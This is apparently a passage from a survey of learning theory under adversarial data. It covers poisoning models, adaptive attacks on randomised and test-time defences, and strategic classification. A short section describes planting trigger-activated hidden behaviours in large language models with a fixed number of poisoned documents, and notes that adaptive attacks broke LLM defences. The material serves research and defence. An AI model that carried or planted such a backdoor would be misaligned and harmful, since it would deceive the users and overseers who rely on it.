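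For deletions and changes to binary labels, k is 2, so the bound doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are. Even so, with n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ examples, ignoring the unknown constant. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, but the bound is far too large to use for choosing m.

The proof has to cover adaptive adversaries that no single oblivious adversary can imitate. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the tosses, an adaptive adversary can change whichever result is rarer, so that all the tosses agree. Any two tosses from this sample then match, and they are equally likely to be heads or tails. Independent draws from one distribution can't produce this pattern. But an oblivious adversary can choose either "always heads" or "always tails", since each changes only half of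 the distribution. A mixture of these two choices reproduces the pattern. For any test, one of the two does at least as well as the mixture, so the adaptive adversary gains nothing.

Blanc and Valiant show that such a mixture always exists, up to a small error. They divide the adaptive adversary's possible outputs into cases so that within each case the subsample looks like independent draws from one permitted distribution. If every corrupted sample formed its own case, a small subsample would be nearly independent, but a single sample may be too unlike D for any oblivious adversary to produce. If all samples formed one case, the distribution would be permitted, but the points could depend on each other, as the coin tosses do. The proof uses cases between these extremes. Each case fixes the values of a small random group of points, after which most small groups of the remaining points are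 nearly independent.

### Where seeing the sample still helps

"Equivalent" here allows a polynomial increase in the sample size, which is unavoidable for some tasks. One example from Blanc and Valiant is estimating the size of a set from random draws. The set has at most N members, each equally likely to be drawn. The learner can estimate the size by counting repeats. With 10,000 draws, a set of 1,000,000 gives about 50 repeated pairs, and a set of 250,000 gives about 200.

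An adaptive adversary who may delete 10% of the draws can remove every repeat in both cases. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which values will repeat and so can barely change the number of repeats. Against the adaptive adversary, the learner needs about N/5 draws, or 200,000 for N = 1,000,000, before repeats outnumber deletions. The required sample size grows like √N against the oblivious adversary and like N against the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors.

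A more standard statistical task shows a similar gap. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to decide whether data with p coordinates come from a Gaussian centred at zero or from one whose centre is at least α away. When p is very large, the number of examples needed is of order pη³/α⁴ against an oblivious adversary and pη²/α⁴ against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. At a corruption rate η of 1%, the test therefore needs about 100 times as many examples against the adaptive adversary. The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary may only add points. Estimating the centre, however, takes the same order of data against both adversaries. Fast algorithms for the testing problem also appear to have no gap, because they seem to need the larger sample against either adversary.

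These results bear on whether a developer should keep training data secret. Canonne and colleagues suggest that secrecy may be a partial defence, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that it adds little robustness. The theorems are compatible with both views, because a factor of 100 is small by the standards of polynomial equivalence but may decide whether a project is affordable.

The equivalence can fail completely when a data point can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) study learners that estimate the distribution itself, and allow an error of any constant multiple of η. They construct a class of distributions that is learnable under oblivious additive contamination but not under adaptive additive contamination, however large the sample.

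The adversary reverses a deletion attack by adding points instead of removing them. Suppose deleting certain points from a sample of distribution q makes it look like a sample of p. An adversary who starts with a sample of p can then add the kind of points the deletion would have removed, which makes the result look like a sample of q.

This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, whose bound grows with k and gives no guarantee when k is infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath describe their problem as somewhat contrived. Computers also store numbers with finite precision, which makes k finite in practice. For an input of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, ln k is about 22,000, so the bound is very large but finite.

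### Malicious and nasty noise for efficient learners

Blanc, Huang and colleagues ask whether a class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise. The answer depends on whether the learner must work for every input distribution or only for a fixed one.

If the learner has to work for every distribution, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be turned into an efficient learner with error at most 1.01(ε(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. With η = 10% and the optimal error under malicious noise of 11.1%, this bound is 20.2%, almost exactly the 2η from before.

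The nasty adversary has two advantages, and the proof removes them separately:

1. A nasty adversary can remove genuine examples as well as add false ones. Removing examples amounts to changing the input distribution, and the learner works for every distribution. It therefore has error ε on the 1 − η of the distribution that remains, and at worst it is wrong on all of the η that the adversary removed.
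2. A nasty adversary sees the whole sample. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem takes care of this.

The team also needed a new way to make the learner succeed with high probability. The usual method is to train on several parts of the data and pick the result that performs best on a held-out part. This can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary can corrupt all the parts in a coordinated way.

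For a fixed distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. This result assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most of cryptography requires. Under that assumption, for any ratio r, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The inputs are uniformly distributed in both cases.

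In this class, the labels of some inputs encode a binary codeword, with each bit repeated many times. The labels of all other inputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the codeword. A malicious adversary can add false copies of a bit but can't remove the true ones at will. The learner treats any bit with contradictory labels as missing and can still narrow the codeword down to a short list, which it then tests on the other inputs. The codewords contain few enough 1s that a nasty adversary can change them all to 0. All codewords then look the same, so the other labels still look random to the learner.

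The construction depends on the uniform distribution. If the distribution could be anything, it might omit the inputs that carry the 1s, and a malicious adversary could fill the gap with false 0s. A malicious adversary would then be as dangerous as a nasty one.

The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label doesn't change their output. An efficient learner of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The rate is halved because a malicious adversary needs two false examples to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the original example and one to take its place.

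The large gap for fixed distributions is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which also holds for each fixed distribution. They compare adversaries who can make the same changes and differ only in what they know. Malicious and nasty adversaries also differ in the changes they can make, since only the nasty adversary can choose which genuine examples to remove. An oblivious adversary who can both remove and add probability is about as powerful as the nasty one.

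### Poisoning aimed at one prediction

A spammer may not care about the filter's overall accuracy as long as one particular message gets through. In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the training sample S and the test example (x, y), and may then replace up to a fraction η of S. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure a learner A by

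$$\Pr_{S,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ within the budget gives } A(S')(x)\neq y\big].$$

A targeted adversary can corrupt the training sample differently for every test input, using its whole budget each time. Suppose ten unusual kinds of message each make up just under 1% of the mail, and the learner can't infer the label of one kind from the others. With a 1% budget, an ordinary nasty adversary can hide the label of one kind, but a targeted adversary can hide the label of whichever kind the test message belongs to, so almost 10% of the mail is at risk.

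In the realizable case, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. A simple voting method shows why an error of this order is possible. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) credits the method to Levine and Feizi. Suppose we split 10,000 examples into 100 blocks, train a cutoff on each, and classify test messages by majority vote. If the adversary can corrupt 10 examples, at least 90 blocks stay clean. The vote can fail only where at least 40 of the cutoffs would have been wrong without any attack. A cutoff trained on 100 clean examples is wrong about 1% of the time, so at most about 2.5% of test messages are at risk.

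Without realizability, deterministic learners do much worse. Suppose 10,000 training examples are copies of one message, which is spam half the time. Even without an adversary, no learner can be right more than half the time. The number of copies marked spam will almost always be within 200 of 5,000, so an adversary who can change just over 2% of the labels can push the majority either way. The adversary knows the true label of the test copy, so it can make a majority rule wrong almost every time.

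A randomised learner limits this damage by changing the probability of its answer gradually. For example, it could raise its probability of answering "spam" steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of copies marked spam rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 1% of the labels then moves this probability by at most five percentage points. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the best possible excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. A randomised learner can achieve this even if the adversary sees its random numbers before corrupting the data.

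Correctly labelled examples can also do harm. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, let the attacker add any number of examples, as long as their labels are correct. Suppose every input between 0 and 1 has the label −, and the learner predicts + on the longest interval that contains no training example. The attacker can make the learner mislabel a chosen input by adding correct examples elsewhere until the gap around that input is the longest. Every new input is therefore open to attack, although the overall error stays small. A learner that predicts + on the shortest interval consistent with the data avoids this, because that interval is empty.

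Blum and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can keep the share of attackable inputs low for every distribution if the attacker has no limit.

### Predictions with a guaranteed budget

Balcan and colleagues' learner returns a label and the amount of corruption that the label can withstand. The label is guaranteed to be correct if H contains the true rule and the adversary has changed no more than this amount of the training data. For each possible label, the learner considers the rules in H that give the test input that label and finds the fewest training errors any of them makes. It then returns the label with the lower count.

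The toy spam filter is trained on ten messages. The six legitimate ones have scores of −3, −3, −2, −2, −1 and 0, and the four spam messages have scores of 2, 2, 4 and 6.

| Score of the new message | Label | Fewest training errors with the other label | Corrupted messages withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Spam | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Spam | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Spam | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 0 | – |
| −2 | Legitimate | 4 | 3 |

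A cutoff that passes the message scoring 5 also passes the training messages scoring 2, 2 and 4, so it makes at least three errors on the corrupted sample. If the adversary changed at most two messages, the true cutoff makes at most two errors on that sample, so it can't pass the message scoring 5.

This is a stronger guarantee than stability, which means only that the adversary could not have changed the answer. The adversary can still make the learner lose confidence, but Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can stay confident on a larger set of inputs. When 1% of the data are poisoned, the learner stays confident on over 80% of inputs for linear classifiers in nine dimensions, given plenty of data and inputs spread evenly over a ball.

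### A fraction or a number of examples

Most of these models state the budget as a fraction of the training data. Blum and colleagues also study attackers who can add at most t correctly labelled examples, and find that about dt/ε training examples keep the attackable share below ε. With m examples, that share is of order dt/m, or d times the poisoned fraction, as in Hanneke and colleagues' result. If d and t stay the same, 100 times as much data reduces that share 100-fold.

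Training on more data doesn't seem to make large language models harder to poison. In experiments published in 2025, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed roughly constant as the training data grew, so the fraction needed shrank.

This is consistent with the theorems for two reasons. Larger models are usually trained on larger data sets, so d may grow along with m. The theorems also concern the average error on natural test inputs. A hidden behaviour may appear only after a trigger phrase that ordinary users never type, so the average error can be close to zero even if the attack works every time.

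Stating an attacker's budget as a fraction of the training data can also misrepresent what the attacker can do. One percent of a billion documents is ten million, more than most attackers could place, but someone who can publish 500 web pages can do so whatever the size of the data set. For models trained on public text, a number of documents is therefore easier to relate to a real attacker, and a small fraction is not in itself reassuring.

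### Corruption in training and at test time

A trigger phrase combines poisoned training data with a changed test input. Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*, propose a definition that covers both kinds of change. Let P be the true distribution and dist a distance between distributions. The learner receives samples from some P̃ within distance δ₁ of P, and must return a predictor ĥ with

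$$\sup_{\mathrm{dist}(Q,P)\le\delta_2} L_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\min_{h\in H}\ \sup_{\mathrm{dist}(Q,P)\le\delta_2}L_Q(h)+\varepsilon.$$

Here L_Q is the expected loss under the test distribution Q, and α is a constant. The distances for training and testing may differ. The training adversary is sample-oblivious, because the learner receives independent draws from P̃. The test distribution can depend on the trained predictor.

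If the same distance measures both the corruption of the training data and the change at test time, a learner can deal with the corruption by preparing for a larger change at test time. It chooses ĥ to minimise the worst loss over distributions within δ₁ + δ₂ of P̃. This region contains every permitted test distribution, since those lie within δ₂ of P. The region itself lies within 2δ₁ + δ₂ of P, so the worst loss of ĥ over the permitted test distributions is at most the lowest worst-case loss that any member of H achieves at radius 2δ₁ + δ₂. The argument assumes that the learner knows P̃ exactly, and ignores how much computation the method needs.

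Suppose half of all inputs are at −1 with label − and half at 1 with label +. Adversaries can move each training input by up to 0.2 and each test input by up to 0.5. The enlarged radius is 0.9, at which a cutoff at zero still makes no errors, so the learner's robust risk is zero. If training inputs can move by up to 0.3, the radius is 1.1 and the bound rises to 50%. A cutoff midway between the observed groups would still work, because it lies at most 0.3 from zero, and a test input would have to move at least 0.7 to cross it but can move only 0.5. A low bound is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

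The converse is false, because a learner can cope with corrupted training data and still return a predictor that is easy to fool at test time. Awasthi and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms for linear regression, mean estimation, and learning linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs. Their method for linear classifiers can handle an adversary who both shifts all the training inputs slightly and replaces a small fraction of them arbitrarily.

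## Attackers who study the trained model

An adversary who corrupts training data can gain from seeing the sample first, and a test-time attacker can similarly gain from seeing the trained model. A model-adaptive attacker studies the model and its defences before choosing inputs. Robust risk already assumes such an attacker, who moves last. Changing the order of moves can change both the lowest achievable risk and the best classifier.

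### Who moves last

Let R(h, a) be the risk of a predictor h under an attack a, which specifies how the attacker moves each input. The right-hand side below is the lowest risk the defender can guarantee if it commits first. The left-hand side is the risk if the attacker commits first and the defender then chooses the best predictor for that attack.

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{h}\ R(h,a)\ \le\ \min_{h}\ \max_{a}\ R(h,a)$$

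The inequality always holds, because moving last is never a disadvantage. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the two sides of the inequality are far apart. Half of all inputs are at 0 with label −, a quarter are at −1 with label +, and a quarter are at 1 with label +. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The defender has only two rules. The left rule labels inputs below −0.5 as +, and the right rule labels inputs above 0.5 as +.

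The attacker should always move the + inputs to 0, where both rules output −. The attacker then only has to choose where to send the inputs that start at 0.

| Risk | Attacker moves 0 to −1 | Attacker moves 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left rule | 100% | 50% |
| Right rule | 50% | 100% |

This has the structure of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The risk is 100% if the defender commits to one rule first, because the attacker then picks the matching move, and 50% if the attacker commits first.

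The difference disappears if both sides may randomise. Suppose the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which rule to use, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result. Each of the attacker's moves then works half the time, and the risk is 75%. If the attacker has to commit first, it can toss a coin to choose its move for each input at 0, and the risk is again 75%. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the two orders of play give the same value when both sides may randomise.

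### When a fixed classifier is just as good

Randomising helps in this example because the defender has only two rules. Suppose we add the rule "always −". Its risk is 50% whatever the attacker does. The attacker can guarantee a risk of at least 50% by moving every input to 0, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. The order of moves then no longer matters, even if the defender doesn't randomise. Pydi and Jog prove the same for every two-class problem with norm-ball perturbations, provided the defender may choose any decision region.

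*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find a suitable fixed classifier. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier answers + at x. For each t from 0 to 1, there is a fixed rule that answers + if p(x) is above t and − otherwise. The robust risk of the randomised classifier is the average of these rules' robust risks over all t, so at least one rule does as well or better. In the example, p is ½ at both ends and 0 in the middle. For t below ½, the rule answers + at both ends and has a risk of 100%. For higher t, the rule always answers − and has a risk of 50%, so the average is 75%, as before.

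In practice, defenders choose from a limited class, such as networks of a certain size, which may not contain the right threshold rule. The same paper gives an exact condition for randomising to help in this case. The "matching penny gap" of an input is the share of classifiers in the mixture that the attacker can fool individually there, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool at once. The robust risk of the mixture is the average robust risk of its members minus the average gap. In the two-rule example, the attacker can fool either rule at 0 but not both at once, so the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. At −1 and 1, a move to 0 fools both rules, so the gap is zero. The average gap is ¼, so the mixture's robust risk is 100% − 25% = 75%. A mixture beats every classifier in the class only if its average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average robust risk and the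 lowest robust risk in the class.

With more than two classes, randomising can help even if the defender may use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, consider five equally likely inputs in a ring, each with a different label. Each input's perturbation set overlaps those of its two neighbours. A fixed classifier can't protect two neighbours at once, because it can give only one label where their sets overlap. It can therefore protect at most two of the five, so its risk is at least 60%. A randomised classifier can give each of the two labels half the time in every overlap, which lowers the risk to 50%. In other arrangements, the difference comes close to 50 percentage points.

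### Attackers who pay for each change

Randomising can also help in two-class problems if the attacker is penalised for moving inputs. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study an attacker whose payoff is the error rate minus such a penalty. They prove that no pair of fixed choices is stable in their version of the game.

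The earlier example shows why. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses 0.3 for each input it moves. If the defender always answers −, moving inputs achieves nothing, so the attacker leaves them alone. But the defender could then label everything correctly by answering + at both ends and − in the middle, and the attacker would respond by moving inputs again.

Now suppose the defender uses "always −" 80% of the time and the perfect rule for unmoved inputs the other 20%. Moving an input raises the chance of an error by only 0.2, which is less than the attacker's penalty for moving it, so the attacker still leaves the inputs alone. The defender is wrong on 80% of the + inputs, which gives a risk of 40% instead of 50%. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier, some mixture of this kind has a lower risk. This doesn't contradict Pydi and Jog, whose attacker has no penalty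 for moving inputs. Against that attacker, the 80–20 mixture would have a risk of 60%, worse than the 50% for "always −".

Experiments with neural networks have been less convincing than the theory. On CIFAR10, Pinot and colleagues measured 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks and 42% for a single adversarially trained one. But *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found mixtures built with existing methods to be more vulnerable than first claimed. Meunier and colleagues found that their own mixtures gained just over one percentage point, and training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

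The usual alternative is to average the scores of several classifiers, which can be worse than using any one of them alone. Suppose every input has label +. One classifier gives half of the inputs a score of 1 and the other half a score of −3, and a second classifier does the reverse. Each classifier is right half the time, but the average score is always −1, so the ensemble is always wrong. In contrast, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that choosing randomly between classifiers never has a higher robust risk than the worst of them.

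### When the attacker sees the draw

Randomising helps only if the attacker does not know the result of the draw. In the two-rule example, an attacker who sees which rule the coin selected can always choose the matching move, and the risk returns to 100%. The same happens if the defender tosses the coin once and keeps the selected rule long enough for the attacker to identify it. The defender therefore has to make a new draw for each input.

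Even fresh draws offer little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Robust risk for randomised classifiers measures the expected error on a single attempt, so it doesn't account for repeated attempts. It is the right measure for a system judged by its average accuracy, but not for a phone that a thief needs to unlock only once. If a fixed classifier is correct on an entire perturbation set, every attempt within that set fails, however many the thief makes.

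Some applications also need a classifier that always gives the same input the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to turn a randomised classifier into a fixed one with robustness close to that of the original. The developer draws many sets of random numbers in advance, runs the classifier with each set and takes a majority vote. The attacker may then know all the random numbers, as with any other fixed model.

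### Attacks that ignore the model can be learned

If the attacker moves first, the defender can treat the attack as ordinary data. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can sample from this distribution and train on the samples, or train a detector to recognise them.

In the two-rule example, an attacker might always move the inputs at 0 to 1, whichever rule is in use. A defender who trains on the attacked data will find that the left rule makes half as many errors as the right one. The risk is still 50%, so the attack does harm, but the defender's task is now an ordinary learning problem.

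A model-adaptive attacker produces different inputs for each model. In data collected while the right rule was in use, inputs move from 0 to 1. If the defender responds by installing the left rule, the attacker moves them to −1 instead, which never happens in the training data. Gilmer and colleagues explain the history of adversarial-example detectors this way. Detectors could recognise the output of a fixed attack, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks that took the detector into account. Gilmer and colleagues think papers might have avoided this cycle by stating who moves first.

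An attacker whose attack must work on unseen models also moves first, because they choose the attack before seeing the model. Pinot and colleagues' theorem implies that, in their game with a penalty, such a transferable attack is always less effective than one designed for the model in use.

### What a test has to include

Testing a defended model h with one attack a₀ measures R(h, a₀), which can be far below the maximum over all attacks, especially if a₀ was designed for older defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility".

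Gradient masking is a common cause of misleading results. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even though the harmful perturbations may all still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can recover useful directions by querying the model or using a different loss function. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average gradients over many draws.

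Many published defences failed for such reasons. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) defeated most of the defences proposed at the time by identifying and getting around masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then defeated thirteen more defences from leading conferences with attacks designed for each one. In 2025, researchers found that language model defences that had held up against existing attacks also failed once attackers adapted to them.

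Carlini and colleagues say that a convincing test requires the developers of a defence to ask which attacks could defeat it, and then show that every plausible one fails. Running well-known attacks with their default settings isn't enough, even the strongest available, because their designers tuned them against other defences. The tests should include several quite different attacks with carefully chosen settings and, following Kerckhoffs' principle, an attacker who knows how the defence works. Carlini and Wagner once tested detectors against an attacker unaware of them, to show that some failed even then. They now discourage other researchers from citing that work to justify such a weak threat model.

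These requirements apply even to research with no security purpose, because an estimate of worst-case performance is wrong if the search for the worst case was poor. Meeting them doesn't prove that a defence works. Pinot and colleagues, for example, gave their attacks the exact weights of the mixture and ran them for 100 steps. Failed attacks only make a claim of robustness more plausible, and a single successful attack within the threat model would refute it.

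### Answering after the attack

A defender who can wait until the attacked inputs arrive may be able to move last. In transductive learning, the learner receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs along with the training data, and only has to label that batch. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, work out what such a learner can achieve when an attacker has perturbed the batch.

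The attacker knows the training data, the distribution and the learning algorithm. It replaces each test input xᵢ with some zᵢ in U(xᵢ). The learner then sees all the zᵢ and returns a label ŷᵢ for each. Its transductive robust risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ \sup_{z_1\in U(x_1),\dots,z_m\in U(x_m)}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}1[\hat y_i\neq y_i]\right].$$

The learner can use the whole perturbed batch to make each prediction ŷᵢ, so the attacker must choose one set of perturbations for all the inputs together. With ordinary robust risk, the predictor is already fixed, and the attacker can choose the worst perturbation of each input separately.

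In the realizable case, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each input z that it receives, the learner considers every input that the attacker could have turned into z. If the perturbation sets are balls of radius r, these are all the inputs within r of z.
2. It looks for a predictor in H that is correct on all of these inputs for every training example, and that gives them all the same label for every test input.
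3. It uses this predictor to label the batch.

The original test input x is among the inputs that could have become z, so the predictor must give x and z the same label. The number of errors on the attacked batch is therefore the same as it would be on the original batch, which the learner never sees. The original inputs are ordinary random draws, so ordinary learning theory bounds the error. With n training and n test examples and a class of VC dimension d, the error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

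$$\frac{d\,\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 1.5%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has also perturbed the training inputs, as long as their labels are correct.

The drawback, as with tolerance, is that the guarantee requires some predictor in H to withstand a larger perturbation set, here one of twice the radius. The attacker can move x by r to z, and the learner requires a constant label at all points within r of z, which can be up to 2r from x. For inputs at −1 and 1 with opposite labels, a cutoff at zero withstands any radius below 1, but the guarantee applies only to radii below 0.5. If no predictor in H is perfect at the doubled radius, the error bound is twice the lowest robust risk at that radius, plus a term of order √(d/n).

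The transductive learner is proper, although no proper learner can solve some of these problems if it must choose a predictor before seeing the batch. In the class where every predictor fails at its own private points, such a learner can't tell which points the attacker will use. The transductive learner sees those points in the batch, so it can choose a predictor that fails only elsewhere.

When Montasser and colleagues published this result, it required exponentially fewer samples in d than the best bound for a learner that commits first. The 2026 results on bagging removed that advantage without needing the doubled radius. The transductive method still has the benefit of using a single predictor instead of a large vote and tolerating perturbed training inputs. Both approaches bound only the average error, so an error rate of 1.5% on 10,000 test inputs allows 150 errors, and an attacker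 may care about just one of them.

### Defences that adjust to each input

Some defences for image classifiers modify the input or the network's weights each time an image arrives. An attacker who knows the procedure can run it in advance on any candidate image, so these defences don't give the defender the last move. The procedure and the network together amount to a more complicated fixed classifier. Similarly, Montasser and colleagues show that any transductive guarantee for a batch of one also gives a classifier that commits first, since it can run the transductive learner on each new input. The defender therefore benefits from moving last only if it uses information that the attacker can't fully control, such as the rest of the batch.

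Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several of these test-time defences with attacks adapted to them. None was significantly more robust than a good fixed model. Some made the underlying network less robust while increasing the computation needed for each prediction.

### Models that change over time

In 2019, Goodfellow proposed that researchers study dynamic models, which change while in use, because an attacker who finds an error in a fixed model can repeat it indefinitely. The two-rule example gives an idea of how much this could help. If the defender switches rules at random before each input and the attacker can't see the switch, the risk is 75%, as with any other coin toss. An attacker who can see the switches can adapt to each one.

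If both sides need time to respond, the average risk depends on how quickly each does so. Suppose the attacker needs two days to find a new attack after the defender changes the rule, and the defender needs one day to notice the new attack and change the rule. The risk is 50% for two days and 100% for one, an average of 67%. If the attacker needs one day and the defender two, the average is 83%. A defender who responds faster than the attacker can therefore do better than the best random strategy, even though each rule on its own has a robust risk of 100%.

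## People and populations that respond to a deployed model

Loan applicants may also study a model before acting, but they want approval and do not care whether the lender makes mistakes. If many of them respond to the model, the population the lender sees depends on the lender's own rule. A prediction can also change events without anyone trying to game it, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down a quiet road that it fills up.

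### Strategic classification

Students from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school could use the number of books to select students. But parents who find out can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model such cases as a game. An institution publishes a classifier f, which outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person with features x may then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

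$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,[f(y)-c(x,y)].$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their features only if they can reach an accepted y for less than 2. The institution wants to maximise

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f(\Delta(x))=h(x)\big],$$

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features.

Suppose applicants with a credit score of 600 or more are qualified for a loan. The loan is worth 2 units to them, and raising a score costs 1 unit per 20 points, so they will raise their scores by less than 40 points to get it. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone above 560 gets a loan. If it sets the cutoff at 640, applicants between 600 and 640 raise their scores to 640 and the rest stay where they are. The lender then makes no mistakes, except on someone with a score of exactly 600, for whom reaching 640 costs as much as the loan is worth.

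The table gives the share of wrong decisions if scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700. The adversary in the last column can move any score by up to 40 points in either direction.

| Cutoff | Nobody responds | Applicants seek approval | An adversary seeks errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 620 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 640 | 20% | 0% | 40% |

The adversary does more damage because it also lowers the scores of qualified applicants, which no applicant would do. No cutoff has a robust risk below 40%, so a lender who planned for an adversary would see no reason to prefer 640 to 600. Hardt and colleagues point out that the two sides' interests often coincide, for example when a good student gets into a good college. Early work on adversarial learning used zero-sum games, which rule this out.

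The best rule is easy to find if the cost has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, which Hardt and colleagues call separable. This includes cases where each set of features has a value and the cost of changing features is the increase in value. Anyone who changes features to be accepted will choose the accepted features with the lowest c₂, so only that lowest value affects who can get accepted. The institution can therefore replace any rule with a cutoff on c₂ and use labelled examples to find the best cutoff. This takes a polynomial number of examples and amount of computation, even if the correct rule h is too hard to learn.

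Getting very close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard for general costs, even if the institution knows the correct decision for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can always find even a local optimum, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

### Costs to the applicants

The cutoff of 640 is accurate, but applicants with scores between 600 and 640, who were already qualified, now have to spend 1 unit on average to show it. An applicant with a score of 605 spends 1.75 units on a loan worth 2. Milli, Miller and colleagues proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that, in their model, any gain to the institution from a stricter rule increases the burden on the people it classifies.

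The burden can also be unequal. Suppose a second group gets only 10 points per unit, so its members can raise their scores by less than 20 points. With a single cutoff of 630, the lender wrongly approves members of the first group with scores between 590 and 600, and wrongly rejects members of the second with scores between 600 and 610. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019), Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found that when one group can raise its scores more easily than another, the institution's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the disadvantaged one.

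Lenders sometimes keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues object that information can leak and that regulations may require openness. Secrecy can also cause errors. If applicants think a score of 600 is enough when the real cutoff is 640, qualified applicants below 640 won't raise their scores to the cutoff and won't get loans. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues analyse this problem in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) and give a condition under which publishing the rule leads to fewer errors.

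*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points to another option, the risk of an audit. Suppose the lender reliably audits 20% of borrowers and fines those with inflated scores 10 units. The expected fine of 2 units cancels the value of the loan, so nobody gains by inflating a score. The lender can then keep the cutoff at 600, at no cost to honest applicants.

### When the costs are unknown

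To choose 640, the lender must know how many points an applicant gains per unit spent. If the gain is only 10 points, the lender wrongly rejects qualified applicants whose original scores are between 600 and 620. If it is 40 points, everyone with an original score above 560 gets a loan.

Hardt and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter on 7,076 user contributions to Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features. Removing a link makes a spam message less valuable to the spammer, for example, so they gave it a higher cost than adding words. They then simulated how spammers would change their messages if their real costs differed from the assumed ones. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the assumed costs were considerably wrong and the spammers made only small changes.

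### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who raises a score by paying off debts may also become more likely to repay. Suppose everyone who reaches 600 becomes qualified. The lender should then judge applicants by their new features, as in the exact-in-the-ball definition. Cutoffs of 600 and 640 now both give no errors, but a cutoff of 600 leads applicants between 560 and 600 to become qualified, while a cutoff of 640 only makes applicants who were already qualified spend more.

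The institution has to know what causes the outcome to distinguish improvement from gaming. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Adding safety features therefore lowers both the premium and the risk, while choosing another colour lowers only the premium. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that any method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem.

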